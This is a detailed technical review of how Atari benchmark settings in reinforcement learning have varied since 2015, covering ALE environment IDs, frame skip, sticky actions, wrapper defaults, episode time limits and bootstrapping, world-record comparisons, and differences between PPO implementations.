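| ID | Frames per decision | Stickiness | Actions | Decisions per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.25 | Minimal set | 20 on average |
| PongDeterministic-v0 | 4 | 0.25 | Minimal set | 15 |
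| PongNoFrameskip-v0 | 1 | 0.25 | Minimal set | 60 |
| Pong-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0 | Minimal set | 20 on average |
| PongDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 | Minimal set | 15 |
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 | Minimal set | 60 |
| ALE/Pong-v5, September 2021 | 5 | 0.25 | All 18 | 12 |
| ALE/Pong-v5, since February 2022 | 4 | 0.25 | Minimal set | 15 |
| Pong-v5 in EnvPool | 4 | 0 | Minimal set | 15 |

The names don't describe the settings reliably. "Deterministic" means only that the frame skip is fixed, so PongDeterministic-v0 still has sticky actions and a memorised sequence of actions will fail in it. Pong-v4 has no sticky actions but repeats each action for a random number of frames. Among Gym's own IDs, only the Deterministic-v4 and NoFrameskip-v4 variants are deterministic in the sense that concerned Machado and colleagues, where an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions.

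The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page lists 14 environment IDs for the game, since most settings also come in a version that returns the console's memory instead of the screen. ALE 0.11 cut the number of IDs across all games from 960 to 210 and kept only the NoFrameskip-v4 and ALE/v5 families. Researchers can still recreate the retired environments by passing the old settings.

### Two papers that both report "Pong"

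Two papers can both report results for "Pong" even though their agents played under different settings. In PongNoFrameskip-v4, with the usual wrapper and a frame skip of 4, an agent makes 15 decisions a second and picks from the minimal action set, and the emulator always executes the agent's choice. In ALE/Pong-v5 with its December 2021 defaults, an agent makes 12 decisions a second and picks from 18 actions, and a new action takes effect late a quarter of the time.

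The action set also changes how an agent explores. Breakout's minimal set has four actions: do nothing, fire, right and left. Firing has no effect once the ball is in play, so an agent that acts at random keeps its paddle still half the time. According to the Farama Foundation's release notes, ALE treats every joystick position with a leftward component as "left" and every one with a rightward component as "right". In the full set of 18 actions, six move the paddle left, six move it right and six don't move it, so a random agent moves the paddle two thirds of the time. DQN starts training with almost entirely random actions, so its early experience would differ in the same way. The random-play score in the human-normalised formula ought to change too, although papers usually copy that number from a fixed table.

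### Frame skip before Gym

Researchers had measured the effect of frame skip before Gym existed. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, trained agents on six games at frame skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180. They counted the frames an agent passes over, so their 0 is what ALE calls 1. Frame skip values in papers from this period need checking for this difference, since Braylan and colleagues give 4 for early ALE work that Castro lists as 5. Their learning method, ESP, evolves a separate population of artificial neurons for each position in a network's hidden layer. They ran each combination of game and frame skip five times, for 200 generations per run.

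| Game | Best frame skip for ESP | ESP score at that skip | HNEAT, acting on every frame | DQN (2013) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 1,737 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34 | 44 | 168 |
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 2,165 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 2,508 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 1,481 | 581 |

The best frame skip varied by game, from a decision on every frame to one every three seconds. Pong and Breakout need fine control of a paddle, and at a skip of 180 the Breakout agents always scored zero. In the other four games, agents did better when they acted less often. Braylan and colleagues suggest that holding an action for longer makes an agent explore more widely and helps it connect actions with consequences that come much later.

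The comparison across methods is weaker than the comparison across frame skips. HNEAT, an earlier neuroevolution method, had run for only 150 generations. At that point ESP had scored 2,020 points in Q*bert, slightly fewer than HNEAT, and it passed HNEAT only with more training. The score is also the highest any agent reached in a single episode, and the emulator was then deterministic. With a cap of 50,000 frames, an episode has 50,000 decisions at a skip of 0 but only about 276 at a skip of 180. Fewer decisions leave far fewer action sequences to search for one lucky game, so some of the benefit of long skips may have come from determinism and might shrink with sticky actions.

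*An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from such gains from frame-skipping, at intervals as high as 180 frames. Longer intervals involve a trade-off even when the environment is not deterministic, because the agent reacts later but has fewer decisions among which to divide the credit for a reward.

### What happened to v5 in February 2022

ALE 0.7.0 introduced the v5 IDs on 14 September 2021, with a frame skip of 5 and all 18 actions, as in the experiments of Machado and colleagues. On 17 February 2022, release 0.7.4 of ale-py, the Python package that contains ALE, changed the frame skip to 4 and the action set to the minimal one, but IDs such as ALE/Pong-v5 stayed the same. According to the Farama Foundation's notes, the new settings matched the literature since DQN.

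An agent trained for 200 million frames makes 40 million decisions under the first definition and 50 million under the second. In Breakout, the second definition also reduces the available actions from 18 to four. If a paper gives the full ID but no ale-py version, readers cannot tell which definition it used. The paper's date is weak evidence because laboratories often keep old packages installed for years. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes*, Gym moved to ale-py 0.7.5 only in May 2022.

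The documentation does not resolve the question either. The Farama Foundation's *Atari* page lists the old v5 defaults, a frame skip of 5 and all 18 actions, even though its instructions are for Gymnasium, which was released after those defaults changed. The page also lists a sticky-action probability of 0 for the Deterministic-v0 IDs, while ALE's own pages list 0.25. The sample code in the announcement of the 2021 release, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, uses the newer settings, a frame skip of 4 and the minimal action set, which were not yet the defaults in that release.

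Farama still describes v5 as following the practices of Machado and colleagues. Since February 2022, v5 has matched those practices on sticky actions but not on frame skip or the action set. A comment in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, part of a compatibility package, still recommends the full action set and cites their paper.

Some maintainers held off on adopting v5 because they wanted more evidence. In April 2022, the contributor carlosluis proposed moving Stable-Baselines3 to the new IDs (*Bump Atari envs version*, 2022). A maintainer replied that some v5 changes were "quite arbitrary" and that v5 first needed a benchmark against v4. The contributor closed the proposal. Stable-Baselines3 still tells users to use its Atari wrapper only with NoFrameskip-v4.

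The emulator behind the older IDs also changed. Gym 0.20, released the same day as ALE 0.7.0, replaced its own copy of the emulator with ale-py but kept names such as Pong-v4. Agents trained on Pong-v4 in August and October 2021 could therefore have run on emulators that differed by several years of corrections.

EnvPool gives "v5" another meaning. According to EnvPool's *Atari* page, its tasks follow NoFrameskip-v4 with the usual wrappers, so they have no sticky actions. Only the prefix distinguishes "ALE/Pong-v5", which has sticky actions, from EnvPool's "Pong-v5", and authors often drop the prefix in tables. Readers who see "Pong-v5" may therefore be wrong to assume that the agent faced sticky actions.

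### Pooled and unpooled frames

In August 2022, GitHub user danijar asked whether the v5 environments merge the last two frames, as the standard wrapper does (*Do the V5 environments perform frame pooling?*, 2022). They don't. An ALE developer answered that this pooling was a design decision for DQN in 2015 and that users should not mistake it for part of the benchmark.

That position is reasonable, but it can cause a problem for anyone who uses v5 without a wrapper. At a frame skip of 4, the agent sees frames 4, 8, 12 and so on. If a game draws an object only on odd frames, the agent never sees it. At the original frame skip of 5, the agent would have seen frames 5, 10 and 15, and the object would have appeared at every other decision. The February 2022 change could therefore make a flickering enemy invisible to an agent that relied on the built-in frame skip.

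Researchers can restore pooling by switching off the built-in frame skip and letting a wrapper handle it, but the software then processes unused frames. In June 2023, danijar reported that the new package ran four times slower this way than the old one. Until then, danijar had kept using an old version of Gym to avoid the slowdown. The developer had a faster version working that month, but in April 2024 another user noted that this version seemed to be stuck in review.

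Wrappers also differ in whether they merge frames before or after converting them to grey. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, that library merges the two colour frames and then converts the result to grey. Gymnasium's wrapper converts the frames first and then merges them. If a pixel is pure red in one frame and pure blue in the next, merging in colour produces magenta, which has a grey level of about 105 out of 255 under the usual weights. Merging in grey produces 76, the higher of the two frames' grey levels (76 and 29). The ALE developer recalled that the DQN team had tried several versions and found colour pooling best, which is the only evidence in the discussion that the order affects scores.

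### Sixteen frames for one decision

Skipping frames twice is a more consequential mistake. If a skip-4 wrapper is added to ALE/Pong-v5, which already has a frame skip of 4, each decision lasts 16 frames and the agent makes only 3.75 decisions a second. Gymnasium's wrapper blocks this combination, but Stable-Baselines3 only warns about it in the documentation and doesn't check for it in the code, so training goes ahead.

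Using the wrapper on top of v5 also distorts what the agent sees, in addition to slowing its reactions. The wrapper pools the last two observations, which are normally consecutive frames but on v5 are frames 12 and 16. Pooling these smears moving objects and still misses anything drawn only on odd frames. A stack of four pooled observations covers 53 frames of play instead of 14. The maximum no-op start grows from 30 frames to 120, because each no-op action now lasts four frames. The effective horizon of a 0.99 discount factor also becomes four times as long in game time.

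Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) used this configuration and disclosed it in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*. Their method adds a bonus to PPO's reward when the agent acts as it did in its best earlier episodes. They trained for 10 million decisions, or 160 million frames at 16 frames per decision, and compared the result with published agents that had made 50 million decisions over 200 million frames. Their agent had a fifth of the decisions but four fifths of the game time. They warn that their agent made fewer decisions while the published agents had finer control, so the comparison does not measure sample efficiency on equal terms.

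Pham and colleagues' main result is a median human-normalised score of 148.4% on 49 games, from a single seed, against 82.0% for published PPO. The two differ in several ways, including frame skip and the neural network. On ten games, replacing an older network with the one they used raised plain PPO's score from 56.4% to 152.6%, without any bonus. When they held the network and frame skip fixed on those ten games, their method averaged 146.6% and plain PPO 142.7%, with a wide spread across seeds. That comparison is fair with respect to the environment, because both agents made a decision every 16 frames.

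The doubled frame skip also complicates one of Pham and colleagues' explanations. Self-imitation learning, a rival method, tended to do better than theirs in games of quick reaction, including Pong, Breakout and Boxing. They had expected this because their bonus does not depend on what is on the screen. But the published scores for self-imitation learning come from agents that could react every 4 frames, and results from Braylan and colleagues suggest that coarser control lowers scores in Pong and Breakout. Pham and colleagues' fixed-network tests, where the bonus helped little in Pong and Breakout, are better evidence for their explanation.

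Because they state the action repeat, readers can work all this out. If they had given only the environment ID and a wrapper's name, readers would have needed to know both default frame skips and realize that they must be multiplied.

### Castro's one-setting experiments

Few experiments separate the effects of these settings from those of the learning code. In 2025, Castro did this by training DQN with the Dopamine library and varying the environment, with five seeds per setting. He tested frame skip and frame stacking on Atari-5, five games chosen to predict results on the full collection. He also compared the minimal action set with the full one, and episodes that end at a lost life with episodes that continue.

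All four settings could change DQN's scores substantially. Castro reports learning curves with 95% confidence intervals but no table of final scores, so his experiments are better for showing that a setting matters than for correcting a published score. The frame-stacking result also supports his argument for treating ALE as a POMDP, since earlier screens would add little if one screen held everything the agent needed.

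DQN's usual learning settings come from work that used a frame skip of 4 and four stacked frames. When Castro changes the frame skip, he also changes how far ahead in game time the discount factor reaches, and an agent tuned for the new value might recover some of the lost performance. The curves therefore cannot show which frame skip is best, but this doesn't weaken his warning about comparing papers, since most researchers also keep the old learning settings.

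The lost-life setting matters most in practice, because popular libraries have different defaults for it. Castro compares the defaults of Gymnasium, Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3. CleanRL, a library of single-file implementations, also uses the Stable-Baselines3 wrappers. The table adds EnvPool. Castro lists reward clipping as on for Gymnasium, but the table lists it as off because the wrapper's source code does not clip rewards.

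| Default | Gymnasium wrapper | Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL | Dopamine | EnvPool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost life ends the episode | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wrapper presses "fire" at reset | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clips rewards to between −1 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stickiness | Set by the ID | None added | 0.25 | 0 |

No two columns in the table have the same settings. Ending the episode when the agent loses a life teaches it that no reward can follow, so it learns sooner to avoid losing lives. DeepMind did this for DQN, but Machado and colleagues advise against it.

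Libraries differ in how they end an episode when the agent loses a life. Stable-Baselines3's wrapper reports the end of the episode but resets the game only after a real game over, so the next episode of Breakout starts with the broken bricks still missing. The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium wrapper resets the whole game whenever an episode ends, so an agent trained with this option sees late stages of a game only if it reaches them on its first life. ALE 0.8.0 added another version that marks a lost life as a truncation. A learning algorithm that handles truncation properly would still count expected future reward after the lost life, which defeats the purpose of the signal.

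The "fire" setting interacts with the lost-life setting in the row above it. Breakout doesn't start play until the player serves the ball, both at the beginning of a game and after each lost life. Stable-Baselines3's wrapper serves the ball whenever an episode starts. If a researcher turns off the option that ends an episode at each lost life, the wrapper serves only the first ball, and the agent has to learn to serve the other four. Turning off this option therefore changes what the agent must learn as well as when episodes end.

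### Corrections to the games themselves

ALE's developers have also fixed errors in individual games and in the emulator without changing the IDs. These are the corrections in the Farama Foundation's release notes that can alter what an agent sees or does, or when its episode ends.

| Date | Correction | What it alters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2015, October 2015, December 2017 | Colour averaging off, on, then off again by default | The screen |
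| December 2017 | Pong's minimal action set | Available actions |
| December 2017 | Q*bert's termination | End of the episode |
| November 2019 | Gravitar's count of lives | Lost-life signals |
| September 2021 | Initial random number | Whether a game repeats exactly |
| February 2022 | Chopper Command's terminal signal | End of the episode |
| February 2025 | Paddle strength in the C++ interface | Movement in paddle games |
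| May 2026 | Direction of continuous actions | Movement in any game using them |

None of these entries comes with scores from before and after the change. The settings with measured effects are those researchers choose through an environment ID or wrapper: sticky actions, frame skip, frame stacking, the action set and the lost-life signal. For the corrections, one can only infer who would have noticed a difference.

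Colour averaging blends consecutive frames so that flickering objects remain faintly visible. It was on in early versions and off in version 0.5.0. The developers turned it back on four months later for compatibility, then finally turned it off in 0.6.0, which also fixed how it worked and added max-pooling as an alternative. An agent that read raw screens from ALE could therefore miss flickering objects after an upgrade, though one whose wrapper pooled frames would have been better protected.

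Gravitar's bug was in the code that detects lives, where one case of a switch statement fell through to the next. It may not have affected agents trained with Dopamine's defaults, but it could have given false signals to agents whose episodes ended at each lost life. Q*bert has a related problem, because the game can stay at zero lives for a few frames before it ends. Even after the 2017 correction, Stable-Baselines3 still has a special rule to avoid counting that moment as an extra episode end.

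The September 2021 correction qualifies the usual claim that Atari games are deterministic. Some games seed their random number generators from the console's state, which ALE had not fully controlled. The developers saw varying degrees of uncontrolled randomness in 20% of supported games. In those games, a memorised script could occasionally fail even without sticky actions. *The Arcade Learning Environment* credits Yuhang Song and Mark J. Nelson with helping to investigate the problem.

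The same release began checking each game file against a list of known checksums to identify which copy of a game a researcher was using. Manufacturers sold cartridges for different television standards, and the American and European versions of a game like Breakout play alike but can look very different. The ALE package has included the game files since May 2024. Older papers rarely identify which file was used.

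Correcting a single game hardly affects a median over the whole benchmark. With 57 games, the median is the 29th score in order, and changing one game's score can move it no further than to a neighbouring score. A correction matters more for claims about a single game. For example, a Chopper Command record set before February 2022 came from an environment that signalled the end of the game wrongly, and it is unclear from the notes whether the error helped or hurt agents.

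The most recent correction, in ALE 0.12.0, concerns continuous joystick control. For 20 months after ALE 0.10.0 introduced this feature in September 2024, it translated some directions into the wrong action. The Farama Foundation gives down-left as an example. Sample code in the 2024 notes appears to have another fault. It compares both directions on each axis with the same positive threshold, so a joystick at rest counts as pointing down and left. If the released code did the same, an agent could not stand still by leaving the stick centred. Anyone who compared continuous with discrete control during those months may have measured the translation error as well as the difficulty of continuous control, and would need to repeat the experiment on version 0.12.0 to separate the two.

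## Episode limits, resets and claims of superhuman play, 2015 to 2026

Atari experiments have ended episodes at game over, at the first lost life, after five minutes or after half an hour, and researchers have often compared scores obtained under different rules. An agent still alive at a time limit loses any points it would have earned afterwards. The rule for ending episodes also affects learning by changing how much future reward an agent expects from each situation.

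### Five minutes for the tester, thirty for the agent

In DeepMind's 2015 experiments with DQN, the agent and the human tester both played episodes of at most five minutes. The agent played each game 30 times, while the tester played around 20 episodes per game after about two hours of practice. DQN's training episodes ended whenever it lost a life, but its test episodes continued until the game was over. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that Rainbow and IQN did the same, and consider this unfair to agents that train without the loss-of-life signal.

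Agents and the human tester at first shared a five-minute limit. Rainbow, IQN and most other papers of the period then let agents play for 30 minutes, although Machado and colleagues kept to five. The tester's scores stayed the same, and in 2026 Lu and colleagues still use them as fixed constants, which DeepMind distributes with its DQN Zoo software. Many human-normalised scores therefore compare an agent's score under a 30-minute limit with a person's score under a five-minute limit.

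The time cap matters a great deal in games that a competent player can survive indefinitely, but not in those the tester lost within five minutes. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, a trained agent never dies in Atlantis and Enduro, and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Raising the cap from five minutes to 30 therefore multiplies the score by about six without any change in how the agent plays.

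A cap also hides differences between good agents. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, Rainbow, IQN and Ape-X (a version of DQN that collects experience with many copies of the game) had almost identical published scores because all three survived to the limit. Readers can't always tell which cap a paper used. The original PPO paper reported 2,311,815 points on Atlantis, which Toromanoff and colleagues thought impossible in 30 minutes. Bellemare and colleagues had made the same kind of mistake in the C51 paper and later published a correction.

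### World records as the yardstick

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed the Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning (SABER). It adopts Machado and colleagues' recommendations (sticky actions, all 18 actions, and no signal when a life is lost) and removes the episode cap, because people set their highest scores over several hours.

ALE's developers originally capped episode length because a few games might never end. Removing the cap exposed faults in the emulator. Battle Zone regularly froze, and more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor ended the game. Yars' Revenge froze less often. One freeze can ruin a whole training run, so SABER ends an episode after five minutes without any reward and limits every episode to 100 hours.

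In long episodes, an agent can also exceed the limit of the game's score counter. When an agent reaches a million points in Asterix, the counter restarts and the emulator gives a reward of minus one million. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore finish with a lower score than a weaker one. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" (2019) replaced the professional game tester's scores with world records from the Twin Galaxies website, which had them for 58 of the 61 games. The formula still divides the agent's gain over random play by the human's gain over random play. In Breakout, random play earns 1.5 points, the tester earned 30.5 and the record is 864, so an agent that scores 400 is at 1,374% on the tester's scale and 46% on the record's.

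On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Most of that mean comes from Video Pinball, where the tester beat random play by only 1,947 points, so the record of 89 million works out at about 4.6 million percent. The median is more informative because it reflects a typical game, in which the record holder was 44 times as far above random play as the tester. DeepMind had described the tester as a professional, while Toromanoff and colleagues call the same scores a beginner's.

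They then trained Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, a variant that replaces Rainbow's C51 component with IQN, for 200 million frames per game. They scored both agents under three episode limits.

| Episode limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: mean | Rainbow: games above record | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: mean | Rainbow-IQN: games above record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
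| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow's published scores look much less "superhuman" when compared with human records instead of a human tester's scores. Their median is about 200% on the tester's scale but 4.20% on the record scale, and they exceed the record in two games.

Even the four games in the bottom row depend on the episode time limit. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so Toromanoff and colleagues assigned each game an artificial score of 200%. Those three games account for most of the agent's superhuman results, and it beat none of the 58 records with a five-minute limit.

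Rainbow's median fell from 4.20% to 2.61% when it was retrained under the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. This 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. However, several things changed at once. The new runs added sticky actions, removed the life signal, used all 18 actions and averaged 100 consecutive training episodes, whereas the original paper had reported the best agent found during training. Most games had a single seed. On the 14 games with five seeds, the median varied by about 0.2 points between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but Rainbow-IQN's 0.3-point lead over Rainbow is less secure.

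World records are an imperfect benchmark because a record is the best single game anyone has submitted, while an agent's score is an average over 100 episodes. Toromanoff and colleagues also had to extrapolate some records from other measures, such as the distance driven in Enduro. An agent can fall far short of a record and still play better than nearly everyone. Comparing agents with records is therefore a good way to test whether they beat the best humans, but it is too strict a test of human-level play.

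Some of the shortfall comes from the rewards the agents were trained on. Ten strikes in a row in Bowling earn a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down a few at a time. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level and collected it until time ran out. SABER's five-minute rule would not stop this loop, because the agent keeps earning points.

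### Records beaten since 2019

Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first agent to beat the tester's score in all 57 games of the usual benchmark. According to *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), it beat the world record in 18 of those games after 100 billion frames of training. MEME, a later DeepMind agent, beat 16 records after one billion frames, and the paper's own agent, LBC, beat 24, also after one billion frames.

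Averages make the agents look stronger than these counts do. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) reports a mean of 125.92% on the record scale for Agent57 and 154.27% for its own agent, GDI-H3. An agent can average above 100% without beating most of the records. In Assault, Agent57 scored 67,213 against a record of 8,647, or 795% on that scale, which alone adds 14 percentage points to a 57-game mean.

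The rise from four records beaten in 2019 to 24 in 2023 does not measure progress, because the protocols differ. On Atlantis, for example, the record is 10,604,840 points. Agent57 (1.5 million), MEME (1.7 million) and LBC (3.8 million) all fall below it, while the much weaker Rainbow of 2019 exceeds it because it was allowed to play for 100 hours. The score table in *Learnable Behavior Control* gives the number of training frames for each agent but no episode cap. If Toromanoff and colleagues were right that 2.3 million points is out of reach in 30 minutes, LBC must have played for longer than 30 minutes.

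In Asterix, LBC averaged 999,999 points, one short of the record of 1,000,000, and the table lists this as a failure. SABER's developers saw the emulator's score counter roll over at 1,000,000, the same number as the record.

Papers that follow the stricter settings still mostly report scores relative to the human tester's. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado use a 30-minute cap, sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal for their agent Wayfarer. Its median score on Montezuma's Revenge was 5,108, which is 107% of the tester's score and 0.4% of the world record. They compare Wayfarer with DQN Zoo's Rainbow and IQN, which trained with the life signal, smaller action sets and no sticky actions. They acknowledge that these differences may favour the older agents.

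### What a time limit teaches an agent

Time limits also affect what an agent learns. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates tasks that last for a fixed time, such as a timed race, from tasks that could go on indefinitely, where the limit only restarts the agent in varied situations. Most standard MuJoCo tasks cut episodes off at 1,000 steps, and learning algorithms commonly treated the cutoff as if the robot had fallen over.

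Many algorithms learn a value V(s), an estimate of the discounted reward still to come from state s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards a target y, which it computes from the reward r and the next state s′:

- if the task has ended, y = r;
- otherwise, y = r + γV(s′).

Bootstrapping means using the current estimate V(s′) in place of rewards the agent has not yet collected. Pardo and colleagues argue that an algorithm should keep bootstrapping when a time limit cuts off an open-ended task.

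Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step and could walk forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The true value of walking is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which equals 100. At the time limit, bootstrapping gives the correct target, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while omitting it gives a target of 1.

The robot's observations don't include the time, so the same posture has a high value target on most visits and a target of 1 when the episode reaches its time limit. The value estimate settles between the two. If episodes last T steps, the limit ends the episode on one visit in T, and the estimate becomes 1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − 1/T)).

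| Time limit | Value of walking, without bootstrapping | With bootstrapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 steps | 91 | 100 |
| 300 steps | 75 | 100 |
| 50 steps | 34 | 100 |

Suppose the robot could also dive forward, which earns 40 points at once and ends in a fall. Under a 50-step limit without bootstrapping, diving looks better than walking, so the robot learns to dive, whereas with bootstrapping it keeps walking.

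Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping at the time limit with PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, using ten seeds. They trained agents on 300-step episodes and tested them on episodes of up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped did far better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. On Hopper, training on 200-step episodes was enough to produce an agent that hopped for a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

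If the time limit belongs to the task, bootstrapping past it would be wrong, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state game. The agent can wait in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for 1 point, after which it loses a point on every step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell how much time remains can't learn that plan, and its best option is never to jump.

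They then added the remaining time to the observations in 19 MuJoCo tasks, which often made PPO better and more stable. On tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, standard PPO did as well at first but then levelled off, because agents reach the time limit more often as they improve and so receive more of the contradictory targets. On Hopper with a 300-step limit, the agent that observed the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, so which Hopper agent is better depends on whether the test stops at step 300.

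Mishandled time limits also distorted a finding about learning algorithms. An earlier study had concluded that a large replay buffer, which stores the past experience an agent learns from, can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result in one of that study's grid worlds, over 30 seeds, then changed only the treatment of the time limit. Learning became much faster, and buffer size made almost no difference.

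Bootstrapping at the episode limit also improved results in later work on simulated robots. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit most easily. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bootstrapping raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground.

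Pardo and colleagues expected episode limits to cause fewer problems in Atari, where agents seldom reached them. But ending training episodes when the agent loses a life, which changed DQN's scores in Castro's experiments, has the same effect on the learning target, because losing one life then counts the same as losing the whole game.

### Two signals instead of one

Gym's single "done" flag didn't show why an episode had ended, so Pardo and colleagues had to remove the time-limit wrapper and modify PPO to run their experiments.

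With the separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags of Gym 0.26, an algorithm for an open-ended task can compute its target as

y = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′),

where "terminated" is 1 if the task itself has ended and 0 otherwise. The program resets the environment when either flag is set, but only termination removes the future reward. If the robot falls on the last permitted step, both flags can be set, and the target is just r.

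Separate flags do not fix old learning code by themselves. If a programmer merges them back into one "done" value to keep an existing algorithm running, the original error returns. It is also easy to use the wrong state for s′, which must be the last state of the old episode. Software that resets automatically may instead give the algorithm the first state of the next episode, and the algorithm then values the robot's final stride as if it had led back to the start line.

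### Three of nine differences between PPO implementations

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also shows how a mismatched episode cap can affect results. The researchers ran five PPO implementations five times each on 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The three strong implementations were Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines, which contains the original PPO code. They performed about equally when averaged over all games, but differed significantly in nine of them.

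Baselines ran on Gym, whose default episode limit was longer than 108,000 frames. The other two ran on Gymnasium, which stopped episodes at 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Hundal and colleagues retrained Baselines with the same limit as Gymnasium.

| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, Gym's limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames | Still a significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
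| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | No |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | No |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | No |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | Yes |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | Yes |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,535 | 9,654 | Yes |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | Yes |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | Yes |
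| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | Yes |

The Atlantis result probably also explains the PPO score that Toromanoff and colleagues had found impossible. The original code reached 2.1 million points under Gym's longer limit, close to the PPO paper's 2.3 million, and 0.8 million under a 30-minute limit.

In Double Dunk and Tennis, the shorter limit raised the score by about ten points. The agents may have learned better because the game restarted more often. They may also have had less time to lose points, since they were losing to their opponents in both games. Average scores can't separate these explanations.

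Six differences remained unexplained. Hundal and colleagues also examined how the libraries clip and average gradients, which determine each network update, but neither explained the differences. Some of the six may be due to chance. They tested each game at the 5% level, and 56 such tests would produce about three false positives even if the implementations were identical. After the correction, five of the six games have p-values between 0.006 and 0.036. Baselines scored almost 50% more on Video Pinball with less time to play, which gives a sense of the noise.

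A difference between Gym and Gymnasium is also unlikely to be the cause in Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon, because the outlier in those games, Stable-Baselines3, ran on Gymnasium, as CleanRL did.

For Chopper Command, the p-value is about three in a billion, and Baselines is the outlier. Baselines scored 841 points, barely more than the 811 that random play earns, while the other two implementations scored between 5,500 and 6,100. ALE's developers corrected the game's end-of-game signal in February 2022. If Baselines ran on an emulator from before that date, a false signal could have lowered its score. Nobody has tested this conjecture. Running Baselines on ALE releases from before and after the correction, with everything else unchanged, would settle it.

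In a smaller comparison of DQN implementations, Hundal and colleagues noticed another difference at the start of episodes. Just after a reset, an agent that expects four stacked frames has only one. Stable-Baselines3 fills in the other three with copies of that frame and Dopamine uses zeros, so their agents receive different inputs for the first few decisions. The researchers did not measure the effect of this difference separately and considered the libraries' different exploration schedules more important.

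### Endless games and thirty-second games in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still set episode limits by hand for particular games. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a new learning algorithm with PPO and others on 40 Atari games. It caps Atlantis at 27,000 decisions, or 30 minutes, because a good agent could otherwise play indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded a score only at game over, so an agent that never finished a game had no score, a problem that a cap on one game doesn't solve. Some agents trained with TRPO, an older relative of PPO, stopped finishing episodes in Elevator Action and Tutankham. To obtain measurable results, the team retrained all the TRPO agents with a cap of 30,000 decisions. In Elevator Action, many of the episodes that reached this cap had returns near zero because the agent had learned to survive but had stopped scoring. Without a cap, an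 average over finished episodes leaves out the games in which the agent survived longest, whether it was scoring heavily or doing nothing.

Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, took the opposite approach and gave every agent exactly 30 seconds. They tested vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 20 Atari games. If a game ends early, a new one starts at once and the clock keeps running. The emulator pauses while the model computes its answer, a short written thought followed by one to ten actions. The model controls the game at ten actions a second, so a run contains 300 actions. (Fu and colleagues count 30 frames to a second and hold each action for three. If those are emulator frames, 30 seconds of their clock is 15 seconds on the original console.)

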